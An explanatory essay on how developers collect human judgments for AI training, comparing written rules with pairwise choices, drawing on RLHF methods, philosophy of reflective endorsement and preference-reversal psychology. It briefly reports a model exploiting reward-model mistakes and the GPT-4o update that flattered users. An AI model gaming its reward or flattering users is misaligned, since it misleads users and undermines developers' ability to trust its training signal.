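# Written rules or pairwise choices: which better captures what raters endorse on reflection?

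## What are the two ways of asking raters how an AI should behave?

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to write by predicting text, but that training doesn't settle how they should treat users, including how frank to be, when to refuse, and how much to say. Developers address these questions in later rounds of training, which require some record of what people want. Part of that record comes from raters, the people whose judgments a developer collects to shape or evaluate an AI system. Developers can ask raters for these judgments in two ways. In spec-first elicitation, a rater states a general rule before the model has produced anything. A "spec", or specification, is a written document stating how a model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. In a pairwise choice, a rater reads two outputs side by side and picks the better one.

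The same person may give different answers the two ways, and then the developer has to decide which answer to train on. One natural standard is reflective endorsement, meaning what the person would still accept after getting the relevant information, taking some time, and seeing where their own judgments conflict. OpenAI's rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, makes a similar distinction for users. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version in which OpenAI asks the model to consider both what a user appears to want immediately and how that user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think. OpenAI's example is someone about to send an angry email.

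### One request, two questions

Suppose a user wants to put savings into opening a café and asks a model for frank comments on the business plan. The plan is weak because it assumes 400 customers a day in a room with twelve seats.

Before seeing any replies, a rater writes a rule that when someone asks for frank comments, the AI should name the most serious problem first and not soften it. The developer then shows the rater two replies. The blunt one opens with the customer count, calls the plan unworkable and advises against signing a lease. The gentle one praises the menu and the location, and suggests taking another look at the estimates at some point. The rater picks the gentle one.

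The rater may have chosen the gentle reply because the blunt one seemed contemptuous, or because the gentle one was longer and looked more thorough. Or the rater may have realised, on seeing an actual reply to an actual person, that the rule had been too harsh. The developer has a rule and a choice that contradict each other (a conflict case), and can't tell from them which one the rater would stand by.

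Developers have written rules for this situation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, says that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and rules out even white lies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company's rules on lying and on warmth could conflict, and resolves this by having the model follow norms of politeness but not tell white lies that could amount to flattery. Neither text specifies how many kind words should come before the mention of the twelve seats.

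### From choices to a trained model

Developers call the pairwise method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the first of the three stages described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the developer trains a model to follow instructions using demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. Raters then compare outputs instead of writing more demonstrations, because ideal answers are expensive and qualities like tone have no single correct version to copy. Many people who could not write a good critique of a business plan can still tell which of two critiques is better.

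From the comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a model that predicts which outputs raters prefer. It takes in a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, the reply's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. If the gentle reply scores 3 and the blunt one scores 2, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the reward model predicts that raters will choose the gentle reply about 1/1.37, or 73%, of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

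Training runs this calculation backwards. The developer already has the raters' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters picked the gentle reply, the best-fitting scores for this pair are about 1 apart. But the reward model has to fit many pairs from different prompts at once, and it learns general features of the replies raters choose.

Predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 2 give exactly the same predictions as 103 and 102. Liu and colleagues note that pairwise data can determine only these differences. A rater who finds both replies unacceptable and picks the less bad one leaves the same record as a rater who would happily send either, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the rater endorses the reply.

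More information is lost in collecting the choices and training on them. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, describes the interfaces that developers use. Raters for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale that didn't allow ties, while other interfaces do allow them. Almost everyone then reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" get the same label. The reward model also has to combine honesty, helpfulness, tone and length into a single number.

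In the last stage the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Pushed too far, this yields text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and maximise

average score − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and τ sets how heavily it counts.

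The choice of τ strongly affects whether the model reproduces the split among raters or almost always gives the reply the majority prefers. Suppose the model can give only the two café replies and starts out giving each half the time. With a score gap of 1 and τ = 1, the best solution is to give the gentle reply 73% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who prefer it. With τ = 0.1, the same gap counts ten times as much, and the model gives the gentle reply more than 99.99% of the time.

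### From a written document to a trained model

Developers usually apply written rules through an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. The earliest large-scale version on record is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, explains its two halves. In the first, the model answers a prompt, receives a principle from the constitution, such as whether the answer is truthful, then criticises its answer against that principle and rewrites it. After several rounds, the developer trains the model on the final versions. In the second, an AI judge reads a prompt, two replies and a principle, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. The developer trains a reward model on those picks and proceeds as before.

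Both methods therefore use pairwise comparison. An AI judge given the rater's café rule as its principle would presumably pick the blunt reply, and the reward model would learn to favor that reply, the reverse of what it learned from the rater's own choice. The methods differ in where human judgment enters and whether a machine has to interpret it first. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise and more bias. Raters' errors vary, whereas a judge that misreads the rater's rule may well misread it the same way thousands of times.

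Rubrics, a newer way to turn text into a training signal, are lists of criteria for judging answers, often written for one particular prompt. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts, and the rubric has ten items. They range from "exactly five distinct artifacts", which is tagged as a hard rule, to consistency of style, which is only a principle. Other rubrics give each item a weight, with negative weights for common mistakes. A rubric for the café plan might give five points for identifying the impossible customer count and two for proposing a fix, and subtract two for undeserved praise. An AI judge checks the items, and the total can serve as the reward. Both replies can fail under a rubric, which a pairwise choice doesn't allow.

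Some methods don't use scoring. For example, Anthropic researchers have trained models on documents written by other language models, including fiction and texts that directly discuss who Claude is.

Developers can use both methods, and the large ones do. By Lambert's figures for 2026, an AI judgment costs less than a cent, while a human one costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Yet leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the chipmaker NVIDIA mixes human and AI judgments when it trains its open models. OpenAI trains towards its Spec and also learns from what users like, and these two aims can conflict. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to their developers' specs, gives the example of the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The Spec explicitly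 discouraged this, and OpenAI's account of the episode mentioned changes intended to make better use of user feedback.

### Four differences that comparisons run together

Written rules and pairwise choices differ in at least four ways, and the data developers collect mix features of both in many combinations.

| What the developer collects | Scope | Timing | Form | Usual author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
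| Pairwise choice | One case | After seeing outputs | Choice | Rater |
| Reason for that choice | One case | After seeing outputs | Criterion | Rater |
| Rule from spec-first elicitation | General | Before seeing outputs | Criterion | Rater |
| Prompt-specific rubric | One prompt | Usually before | Criterion | Language model |
| Published spec | Mostly general | Before, then revised | Criteria, with sample choices | Company staff |

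Guidance can be general or case-specific. The café rule covers every weak plan that anyone submits, while the choice covers only this one. Written guidance can also be case-specific, as rubrics show, and rulebooks contain cases. The Model Spec includes sample prompts with one compliant reply and one violation, which are in effect pairwise choices. In one of them, about a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant reply helps with the plan and the violation first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Generality also comes in degrees. Askell and colleagues mostly prefer explained values and contextual judgment to strict rules because, they argue, rules often fail to anticipate situations. They favour firm rules mainly where errors would have severe consequences.

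Researchers can ask raters what they want from an AI before or after the raters see its outputs. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) distinguishes "general" principles, which people form from concerns about what an AI might do, from "contextual" ones, which they form from experience with actual outputs. These labels tie timing to scope, and the two are easy to confuse. The paper compares two existing datasets: PRISM, whose participants described the principles an AI should follow before they talked to any model, and HelpSteer2, whose raters explained their preferences after reading the replies. The HelpSteer2 reasons focused on directness and on correct, helpful answers, while tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in PRISM.

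Bell and colleagues attribute this largely to exposure. If a model already behaves well in some respect, raters who look at its outputs have no reason to mention it, and rare dangers seldom appear in ordinary prompts. This explanation is plausible, and it supports asking people before they see any outputs. But the two datasets came from different people answering different questions, so timing alone may not explain the gap. Asking early also has the opposite weakness. The café rater, who wrote without having seen a contemptuous reply, had no reason to add a clause about contempt.

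When raters only choose between two replies, developers have to guess the reason, which a written criterion would give. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a nonsense prompt in which a user reports having "a flurk in my glooben". Both replies politely ask for clarification, and the rater preferred the longer one, which quotes the odd words back and asks what they mean. A developer who saw only that choice might wrongly conclude that the model should be trained to give more detail. The rater's written explanation was about tone: the other reply seemed a little snarky, and its request to rephrase "in English" seemed dismissive.

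Criteria also leave gaps. OpenAI calls "be honest" a good value "but not a complete decision procedure". If the gentle café reply had stated the seating problem clearly in its third sentence, two people who accept the frankness rule could disagree about whether the reply complied.

Comparisons of the two methods may overlook authorship more often than any other difference. Claude's constitution lists Anthropic staff and "several Claude models" among its authors. Dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and anyone at OpenAI can propose changes. The public mostly contributes by reacting to existing text. For example, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking people where they disagree with the balance its October version strikes. Spec-first elicitation from raters is therefore rare, even though training on a spec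 is ordinary practice.

The best-known exception is Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles and voted on them. Anthropic (2023) turned the results into a constitution of 75 principles for training a model. The constitution is almost entirely general and stated in advance, but its opening principles all begin "Choose the response that", so an AI judge can use them as criteria in pairwise choices.

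Raters also work under company rules. According to Lambert, the developer and the firm that supplies the raters agree on detailed instructions before a project starts, and outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI released one set in 2022, for its InstructGPT model, with pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are. A rater who picks the gentle café reply may prefer it or may be following the instructions. Comparing a published constitution with such choices mostly compares a company's staff with its contractors. To test which method better tracks what raters endorse, the same person has to supply both the rule and the choice.

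## What does it mean to endorse something on reflection, and how can it be tested?

The café rater wrote a rule that called for frankness and then picked the gentle reply. To learn which the rater endorses, a developer needs a third judgment from the same person that has a better claim to be what they really think. Philosophers have long argued about what gives a judgment that standing, mostly when thinking about justice or what makes a person's life go well. Their proposals can still be turned into experiments, and their critics' objections show where those experiments could go wrong.

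### Fitting rules and cases to each other

Nelson Goodman described the best-known procedure in the 1950s and applied it to logic. People amend a rule of inference if it allows a conclusion they refuse to accept, and they give up a conclusion if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls brought the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point, when a person's principles and judgments agree.

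Rawls wanted to start reflection from "considered judgments", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also excluded hesitant judgments. Joseph Raz objected that low confidence is no reason to discard a judgment before reflection has started. His objection also applies to raters, since their hesitant choices are probably the ones that reflection would change most.

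In a narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit the judgments they already hold and smooths out a few irregularities. In a wide one, they also weigh rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and findings from fields such as psychology, and they may revise anything. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process. The wide version matters because a principle can fit someone's judgments and still be one they would disown. A Harvard course handout quotes Rawls's remark that we may want to change our judgments "even though these principles are a perfect fit". For example, a rater who learns that "prefer the longer reply" predicts nearly all of their choices is already close to a narrow equilibrium, but most people in that position would want to change how they judge replies.

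### Wanting to want, and knowing more

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account is based on people's desires about their own desires and doesn't need principles. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on their work. If the person wants the desire to concentrate to move them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's view that such a person feels a lack of freedom in the "discrepancy between his will and his second-order volitions". A "wanton" addict has the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one they act on.

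The café rater may likewise enjoy gentle replies but wish that this taste didn't influence the model. Or the rater may not care either way, in which case there is no endorsement for more questioning to uncover.

Carlsmith (2021) points out in *On the limits of idealized values* that the higher desire is still just a desire, so it isn't obvious why it should take priority over the lower one. A rater's wish to be someone who values frankness could be shallower than the desire it conflicts with. In his later work, Frankfurt argued that a person's wholehearted commitments are the ones that count. That may stop the regress of desires about desires, but it is hard to distinguish a wholehearted commitment from a confident pose using a questionnaire.

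Other philosophers ask what a person would want if they knew enough. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that rational desires are those that survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. In a 1986 paper reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) imagines an ordinary person, A, and an improved version, A+. A+ knows everything about A's psychology and circumstances, has unlimited imagination, and reasons about means and ends without error. Roughly, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation.

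Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make things worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

The account relies on the informed self's advice because that self's own needs differ from the person's. An article co-written by crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It is worthwhile for them to look up the session times, but their fully informed self has no wish to look because it already knows them. Similarly, an informed rater doesn't need to be told about the café's twelve seats, but may want the model to tell an owner who hasn't noticed the problem.

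### Can an ideal self settle the matter?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. People change over the years, so one person has many possible informed selves, and these may give conflicting advice. Some experiences also rule out others. For example, someone who has been kissed many times can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Sobel also argued that an ideal self who lived each possible life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and recovered all the memories at the end might be unable to judge those lives fairly, or might go insane. It might even look down on the ordinary person's life and conclude that that person would be better off dead.

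Connie Rosati raised two further problems in 1995, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. First, the adviser needs empathy to understand how blunt criticism hurts a friend, but a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic adviser recommends. Second, an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference for one of those lives.

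Much of this difficulty goes away when the options are two replies about a café, because a rater can read both in a couple of minutes and doesn't have to live two lives to compare them. Norlin also notes that the objections apply to a self that knows everything about its options, but not to one that knows everything the person is capable of knowing. An experiment can aim for what Rosati herself calls "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

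To handle conflicts between a person's possible selves, crazy88's article borrows Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament and suggests one in which many extrapolated versions of the person vote and trade. The article offers this as a practical way to learn what someone values, not as a definition of value, and acknowledges that the result could depend on which versions are included.

Rosati also objected that these accounts identify a person with their current motives and so leave out ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replied that personal ideals are part of a person's motivation. On that view, the frankness rule could express an ideal that the rater's choices don't yet meet, and a developer shouldn't dismiss the rule as something the rater merely says.

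David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks a person's desires make things good for them should idealise those desires. He argued that we check a watch's batteries because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it the correct time, the watch could never be wrong. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defended idealising against this argument, despite his earlier criticisms of full information. He says a misinformed desire is for the option as the person falsely imagines it. He compares idealising to a careful test of which ice cream people like best, in which they cleanse their palates, arrive equally hungry and try the flavours in varied orders. These controls make sure that people are reacting to the actual flavours, without presupposing a right answer about which is best. I find this reply convincing for raters.

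Someone who picks the gentle reply while wrongly believing it mentions the seating problem hasn't really chosen the reply the user would get.

The order of reflection is a bigger problem. Rawls accepted that one person could reach different equilibria depending on the course of their reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found order and framing effects among professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. Defenders answer that people who know about such effects can correct for them. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the people most practised at reflection show the same effects.

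Carlsmith doubts that there is any fact about what a person would endorse on reflection beyond what the chosen procedure produces. Someone has to choose how the ideal self reflects. If that choice is based on the person's present attitudes, those attitudes may conflict. If it is based on the idealised attitudes, the argument is circular, because a successfully brainwashed person would also approve of the process that produced their views. Carlsmith argues that people must partly create their values by choosing.

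He allows that different ways of reflecting may lead to the same answers on some questions, even if never on all of them. Thinking longer might never settle how gentle the café reply should be, but almost every way of thinking about it rules out hiding the seating problem. A commenter on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument, suggests that when some informed selves prefer one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable. An experimenter would therefore need to name the procedure, try more than one, and allow for cases with no answer.

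### Five tests

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) observes that there have been almost no attempts to make the method of reflective equilibrium formally precise. Anyone who wants to measure reflective endorsement therefore has to make choices that philosophers left open.

The reconciliation test comes closest to reflective equilibrium. A researcher shows the rater the frankness rule and the gentle choice together, points out the conflict, and lets the rater change the rule, the choice, both or neither. The researcher can then see directly which one the rater keeps. But the equilibrium is narrow unless the researcher also supplies arguments and rival rules. Some people may also change an answer only to look consistent.

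Asking raters the same question again after a delay measures how noisy their answers are. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of picking the gentle reply each time, regardless of earlier answers. Two answers will then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If the match rate is low, the developer shouldn't read much into any single answer. But when an answer changes, the developer can't tell from this test whether the rater wasn't paying attention or changed their mind after thinking more during the delay.

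Asking raters again after giving them more information follows Brandt and Railton. A researcher could point out that seating 400 customers a day in twelve seats means a new customer in every seat every 18 minutes for ten hours, then ask whether the rater still prefers the reply that glossed over this. If the answer changes, the facts made a difference. But other facts might have changed it back, and choosing which true facts to present can amount to persuasion. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist might dread that change before reading the novel, but would endorse egoism afterwards.

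People often learn what is good for them by seeing the consequences, and raters could judge replies the same way. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then happens to buy some 7-Up, recovers, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever knowing why they help. To get hindsight feedback, a researcher could tell raters what the café owner did after reading a reply, or simulate the outcome. This can reveal drawbacks that raters missed when they had only the text. But luck can also affect their judgments, since a badly advised owner may prosper, and nobody observes what the other reply would have led to. Railton also thinks that people can live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

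Researchers can also ask raters to delegate by deciding whether the next 100 users get answers from an AI that follows the rater's written rule or from a model trained on the rater's choices. This test is close to Frankfurt's question about which of one's own attitudes should take effect, and it covers cases the rater hasn't thought of. But it measures trust, which may be misplaced. Some raters may pick the rule because following rules sounds responsible. Showing them unlabeled sample answers from both would reduce that problem.

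### Two traps

Stability is easy to measure, but it does not show endorsement, because a bias can also be stable. The rater with an 80% leaning towards gentle replies matches their earlier answer 68% of the time, while a rater who always picks the longer reply matches it every time. The study of philosophers suggests that asking people to think harder may not help. A better check is to change something the rater considers irrelevant. For example, the researcher can ask whether length should count, then pad the blunt reply with repetition and see whether the choice flips.

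The other mistake is to reward consistency with general principles, which favours rules from the start. If a researcher tells raters that their choice broke their rule and asks only whether they'd like to correct the choice, they aren't invited to revise the rule. Counting a judgment as reflective only when a principle supports it also favours rules, because a rule is already a principle. People may have no principles to offer, or may hold conflicting ones, and someone can reasonably think that tact has to vary from case to case.

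Reflective equilibrium doesn't require favoring the rule over the choice. Rawls's official account does call for principles, but the index to his *Political Liberalism* defines equilibrium as agreement among judgments "at all levels of generality", which would include a person who has only particular judgments. T. M. Scanlon adds that the method is incompatible with treating any class of judgments as justified in advance. A fair test therefore uses the same wording to offer raters the chance to revise the rule or the choice, varies which offer comes first, and lets raters leave the conflict unresolved. Researchers should also watch for bias toward the choice, since two vivid replies on a screen may outweigh one abstract sentence. Showing raters other cases that the rule covers would help to balance the two.

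### An invented example with 200 cases

In a hypothetical example, a rater writes a set of rules and then makes 200 pairwise choices. Researchers apply the rules to the same pairs, and the rules favour one reply in each. (With vaguer rules, such as "be helpful", many pairs would have no clear answer, and the researchers would have to count those separately.) The rules and the choices agree on 150 pairs and conflict on 50. The researchers then collect a reflective judgment on every pair, using a test they chose beforehand, and give a method one point whenever its answer matches that judgment.

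| Outcome | Cases | Points for rules | Points for choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and choice agree, and the rater endorses their answer | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Rule and choice agree, and the rater rejects their answer | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict, and the rater sides with the rule | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Conflict, and the rater sides with the choice | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Conflict, and the rater sides with neither | 10 | 0 | 0 |
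| Total | 200 | 164 | 156 |

The rules score 82% and the choices 78%, a gap of eight cases. The whole gap comes from the 50 cases where the two methods disagree, because in the other 150 they give the same answer and are right or wrong together. If the rater had rejected all 150 shared answers, both scores would be far lower, but the gap would still be eight cases.

When the rule and the choice conflict, the rater sides with the rule 48% of the time, with the choice 32%, and with neither 20%. A developer needs both these figures and the share of cases that conflict. If only four cases in 200 conflicted, switching methods would change at most 2% of the answers, though those could be the serious ones.

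The rule or the choice earns a point if it picked the reply the rater finally endorses, whatever else the rater edits. Suppose the café rater adds "unless it would sound contemptuous" to the rule and stays with the gentle reply. The choice gets the point, because the original rule picked the other reply. The amended rule may do better than both, but we would have to test it on new cases to find out.

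"Neither" can mean that the rater wants a third reply, perhaps one that states the seating problem kindly, in which case both methods have failed. It can also mean that the rater finds both replies acceptable or can't decide. Researchers should record these cases separately. Giving each method half a point for a tie wouldn't change the difference between their scores.

A lead of 24 to 16 is also weak evidence. If the rater picked between rule and choice by tossing a fair coin, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 27% of the time. With 40 decided cases, the split would have to reach 27 to 13 to pass the usual 5% threshold. This calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but one badly worded rule could produce a dozen of the conflicts. A real study would need many raters.

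The 150 cases of agreement can still serve as a check on the test. The rater abandoned the shared answer in 10 of them, or about 7%. If the rater had abandoned it in 60 of them, the test itself would probably be causing people to change their answers, and the results from the conflict cases would be suspect too.

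## Why do preferences reverse when the question is put differently?

The café rater could have contradicted their own rule without being careless or changing their values. Since around 1970, psychologists have produced similar contradictions in experiments, mostly with gambles, consumer goods and job candidates. These are called preference reversals: a person ranks A above B when asked one way and B above A when asked another way. The classic experiments show which features of a question can change the answer, but they didn't involve AI outputs, so applying them to raters takes some inference.

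### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets that were worth nearly the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first picked which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Anyone who attaches a single value to each bet should ask more for the one they chose.

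The 173 students in the first experiment chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot 88% of the time. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. The students hadn't been indifferent when they chose, since on a four-point scale their preference was about as strong for the safe bets they later priced lower (3.10) as for the ones they later priced higher (3.06).

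Random mistakes can't explain these reversals. Suppose a student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes makes a mistake when choosing or pricing. Fitting the first experiment would require p(1 − p) to be 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25.

Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran 14 students individually, let them play the bets for money, and collected every choice and price three times, reminding them of their earlier answers before the last round. Six students still reversed in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. In the transcript of one student's interview, the safe bet is a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and the long shot an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600, with small losses otherwise. He contradicted himself all three times by choosing the safe bet but putting a higher price on the long shot. He priced the safe bet at 400 points every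 time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, although the long shot pays only about 385 points on average.

Someone with these preferences can lose money without playing either bet. If the student bought the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and sold that for 400, he would be 150 points down and own neither bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained this to students who were reluctant to change their answers, and two of the eleven they interviewed still refused. In a replication, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that gamblers in a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences, even with bets that lose money on average.

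Preferences probably reverse because pricing and choosing draw attention to different things. A price is in dollars, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. Choosing has no obvious starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible loss affected only students' choices, and the size of the prizes affected only the prices they set. Students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger loss, and 34% when it had the smaller one.

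### Choosing and matching

*Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching. In a matching task, people see two options with one number missing and fill in the number that makes them equally attractive.

Suppose one bicycle helmet scores 90 for safety and costs $120, while another scores 80 and costs $50. A shopper choosing between them may take the safer helmet because safety matters most to them. In the matching version, the shopper isn't shown the safer helmet's price and has to write in the price that would make the two helmets equally attractive. If they write $90, they would pay $40 more for the extra safety. This implies they would take the cheaper helmet at the real prices, which differ by $70.

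People give the most important attribute more weight when they choose between two options than when they match them, which means adjusting one option until it is as good as the other. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, extended it to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose or judged how strongly they preferred one option than when they matched or gave a value in money. Rating scales fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins conclude that the difference is between qualitative and quantitative tasks. People can choose with only a good reason to take one option, but to match they have to decide how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of another.

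A rubric with points also has to set how much of one quality makes up for less of another. If the prominence effect applies here, a rater who thinks honesty matters most might pick a slightly more honest reply over a much kinder one, then write a rubric under which the kinder reply wins. This could happen even if the rater is careful both times. Researchers have found a related mismatch between ratings and rankings of AI answers.

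### Two dictionaries, together and apart

One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments said that the worth of a long shot seen alone "changed because it wasn't being compared with something". The experiments couldn't test this explanation separately, because the students chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) isolated the effect of comparison by asking for a price both when the options were shown together and when they were shown alone.

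Hsee had 116 students imagine that they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students priced both dictionaries (joint evaluation), while others saw and priced only one (separate evaluation). Students who saw both offered more for the larger, torn dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, intact dictionary offered more. The difference in separate evaluation was weak (p = 0.1), but the change between the two modes was highly significant.

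Hsee found the same pattern with job candidates and CD changers. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average salaries and prices that students offered:

| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 programs written, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs written, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
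| CD changer with 0.003% distortion, holds 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer with 0.01% distortion, holds 20 discs | $204 | $256 |

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. In separate evaluation, the price therefore depends largely on the cover and little on the number of entries. Seeing the other dictionary helps students judge the number of entries, so it affects the price more.

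An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when people understand it. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows exactly what $50 is but not whether it's a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. To test the idea, they asked 294 students to rate a university applicant's potential from a single exam score. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average of 5.1 out of 10 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.8. When students knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the averages were 3.0 and 8.3.

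The same kind of information removed the CD changer reversal. Hsee told some students that distortion in most models ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%, which had much the same effect as showing them a rival product. These students offered more for the low-distortion model whether they judged the two models together ($222 against $186) or separately ($222 against $177).

### Do people have preferences before anyone asks?

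By 1982, Slovic, Lichtenstein and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had gathered evidence that equivalent ways of asking a question produce systematically different answers. Many researchers concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, from whatever considerations stand out at the time. Tversky said that perhaps the major observation behind this approach was that people's choices depend on how they are asked.

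People whose preferences reverse can still have values. Hsee's students all knew that less distortion was better and that a torn cover was worse, and they could easily have chosen between two CD changers that differed only in distortion. But they had no settled view of how much distortion to accept for room for 15 more discs. Reversals appear mostly in trade-offs of this kind. This suggests that raters will have trouble weighing frankness against kindness or completeness against brevity, but much less trouble choosing between a true reply and an otherwise identical false one.

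A person's answers can reverse even when their values stay fixed. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that, under certain conditions, people seemed to add the value of the odds and the value of the prize when they rated how attractive a gamble was, but to multiply them when they set a price, and that the underlying values could be the same in both tasks. For example, someone might value the odds of a safe bet at 0.99 and its prize at 0.2, and the odds of a long shot at 0.33 and its prize at 0.7. Adding these values puts the safe bet ahead, 1.19 to 1.03, but multiplying them puts the long shot ahead, 0.231 to 0.198.

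Reflection also constructs preferences. A rater who spends an hour working out how much bluntness to accept may never have had a view on it before, and may still endorse the result. But if both the rule and the choice are constructed, a developer can't treat either one as a direct measure of a preference the rater already had, even though economists have traditionally taken choices to reveal what people prefer.

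### Two summaries of a lease

Raters usually compare two replies, while users usually read one. Hsee's results suggest that this difference matters for AI feedback, but this is an inference, because his studies used products such as dictionaries and CD changers.

Suppose a tenant gives a model a 30-page lease and asks which clauses to worry about. One reply lists nine clauses in untidy paragraphs, and another lists five in a clean layout. If each rater saw only one reply, the shorter one would probably score higher, because raters can see that it is tidy but can't tell whether five clauses are enough without reading the lease. Raters who saw both replies would notice that the longer one lists four more clauses, and would probably prefer it.

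Whether the comparison has helped depends on what those four clauses cover. If they cover bicycles in the hallway and the colour of the window blinds, the rater has given weight to a difference that no tenant would care about, and a model trained on such choices would give users longer and messier answers. But if one of them lets the landlord end the lease at 30 days' notice, the comparison has revealed a serious flaw in the shorter reply. A tenant who reads only that reply can't see that the clause is missing, and may be satisfied with the answer and sign the lease.

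Better information would make the rater's choice more trustworthy, even though the choice would look the same to the developer. A lawyer's list of the clauses that matter in this lease would serve the same purpose as the range of distortion figures in Hsee's experiment. With that list, even a rater who saw only the shorter reply could mark it down for the missing notice clause. The tenant's thumbs-up can't replace the list, because the tenant also read only one reply.

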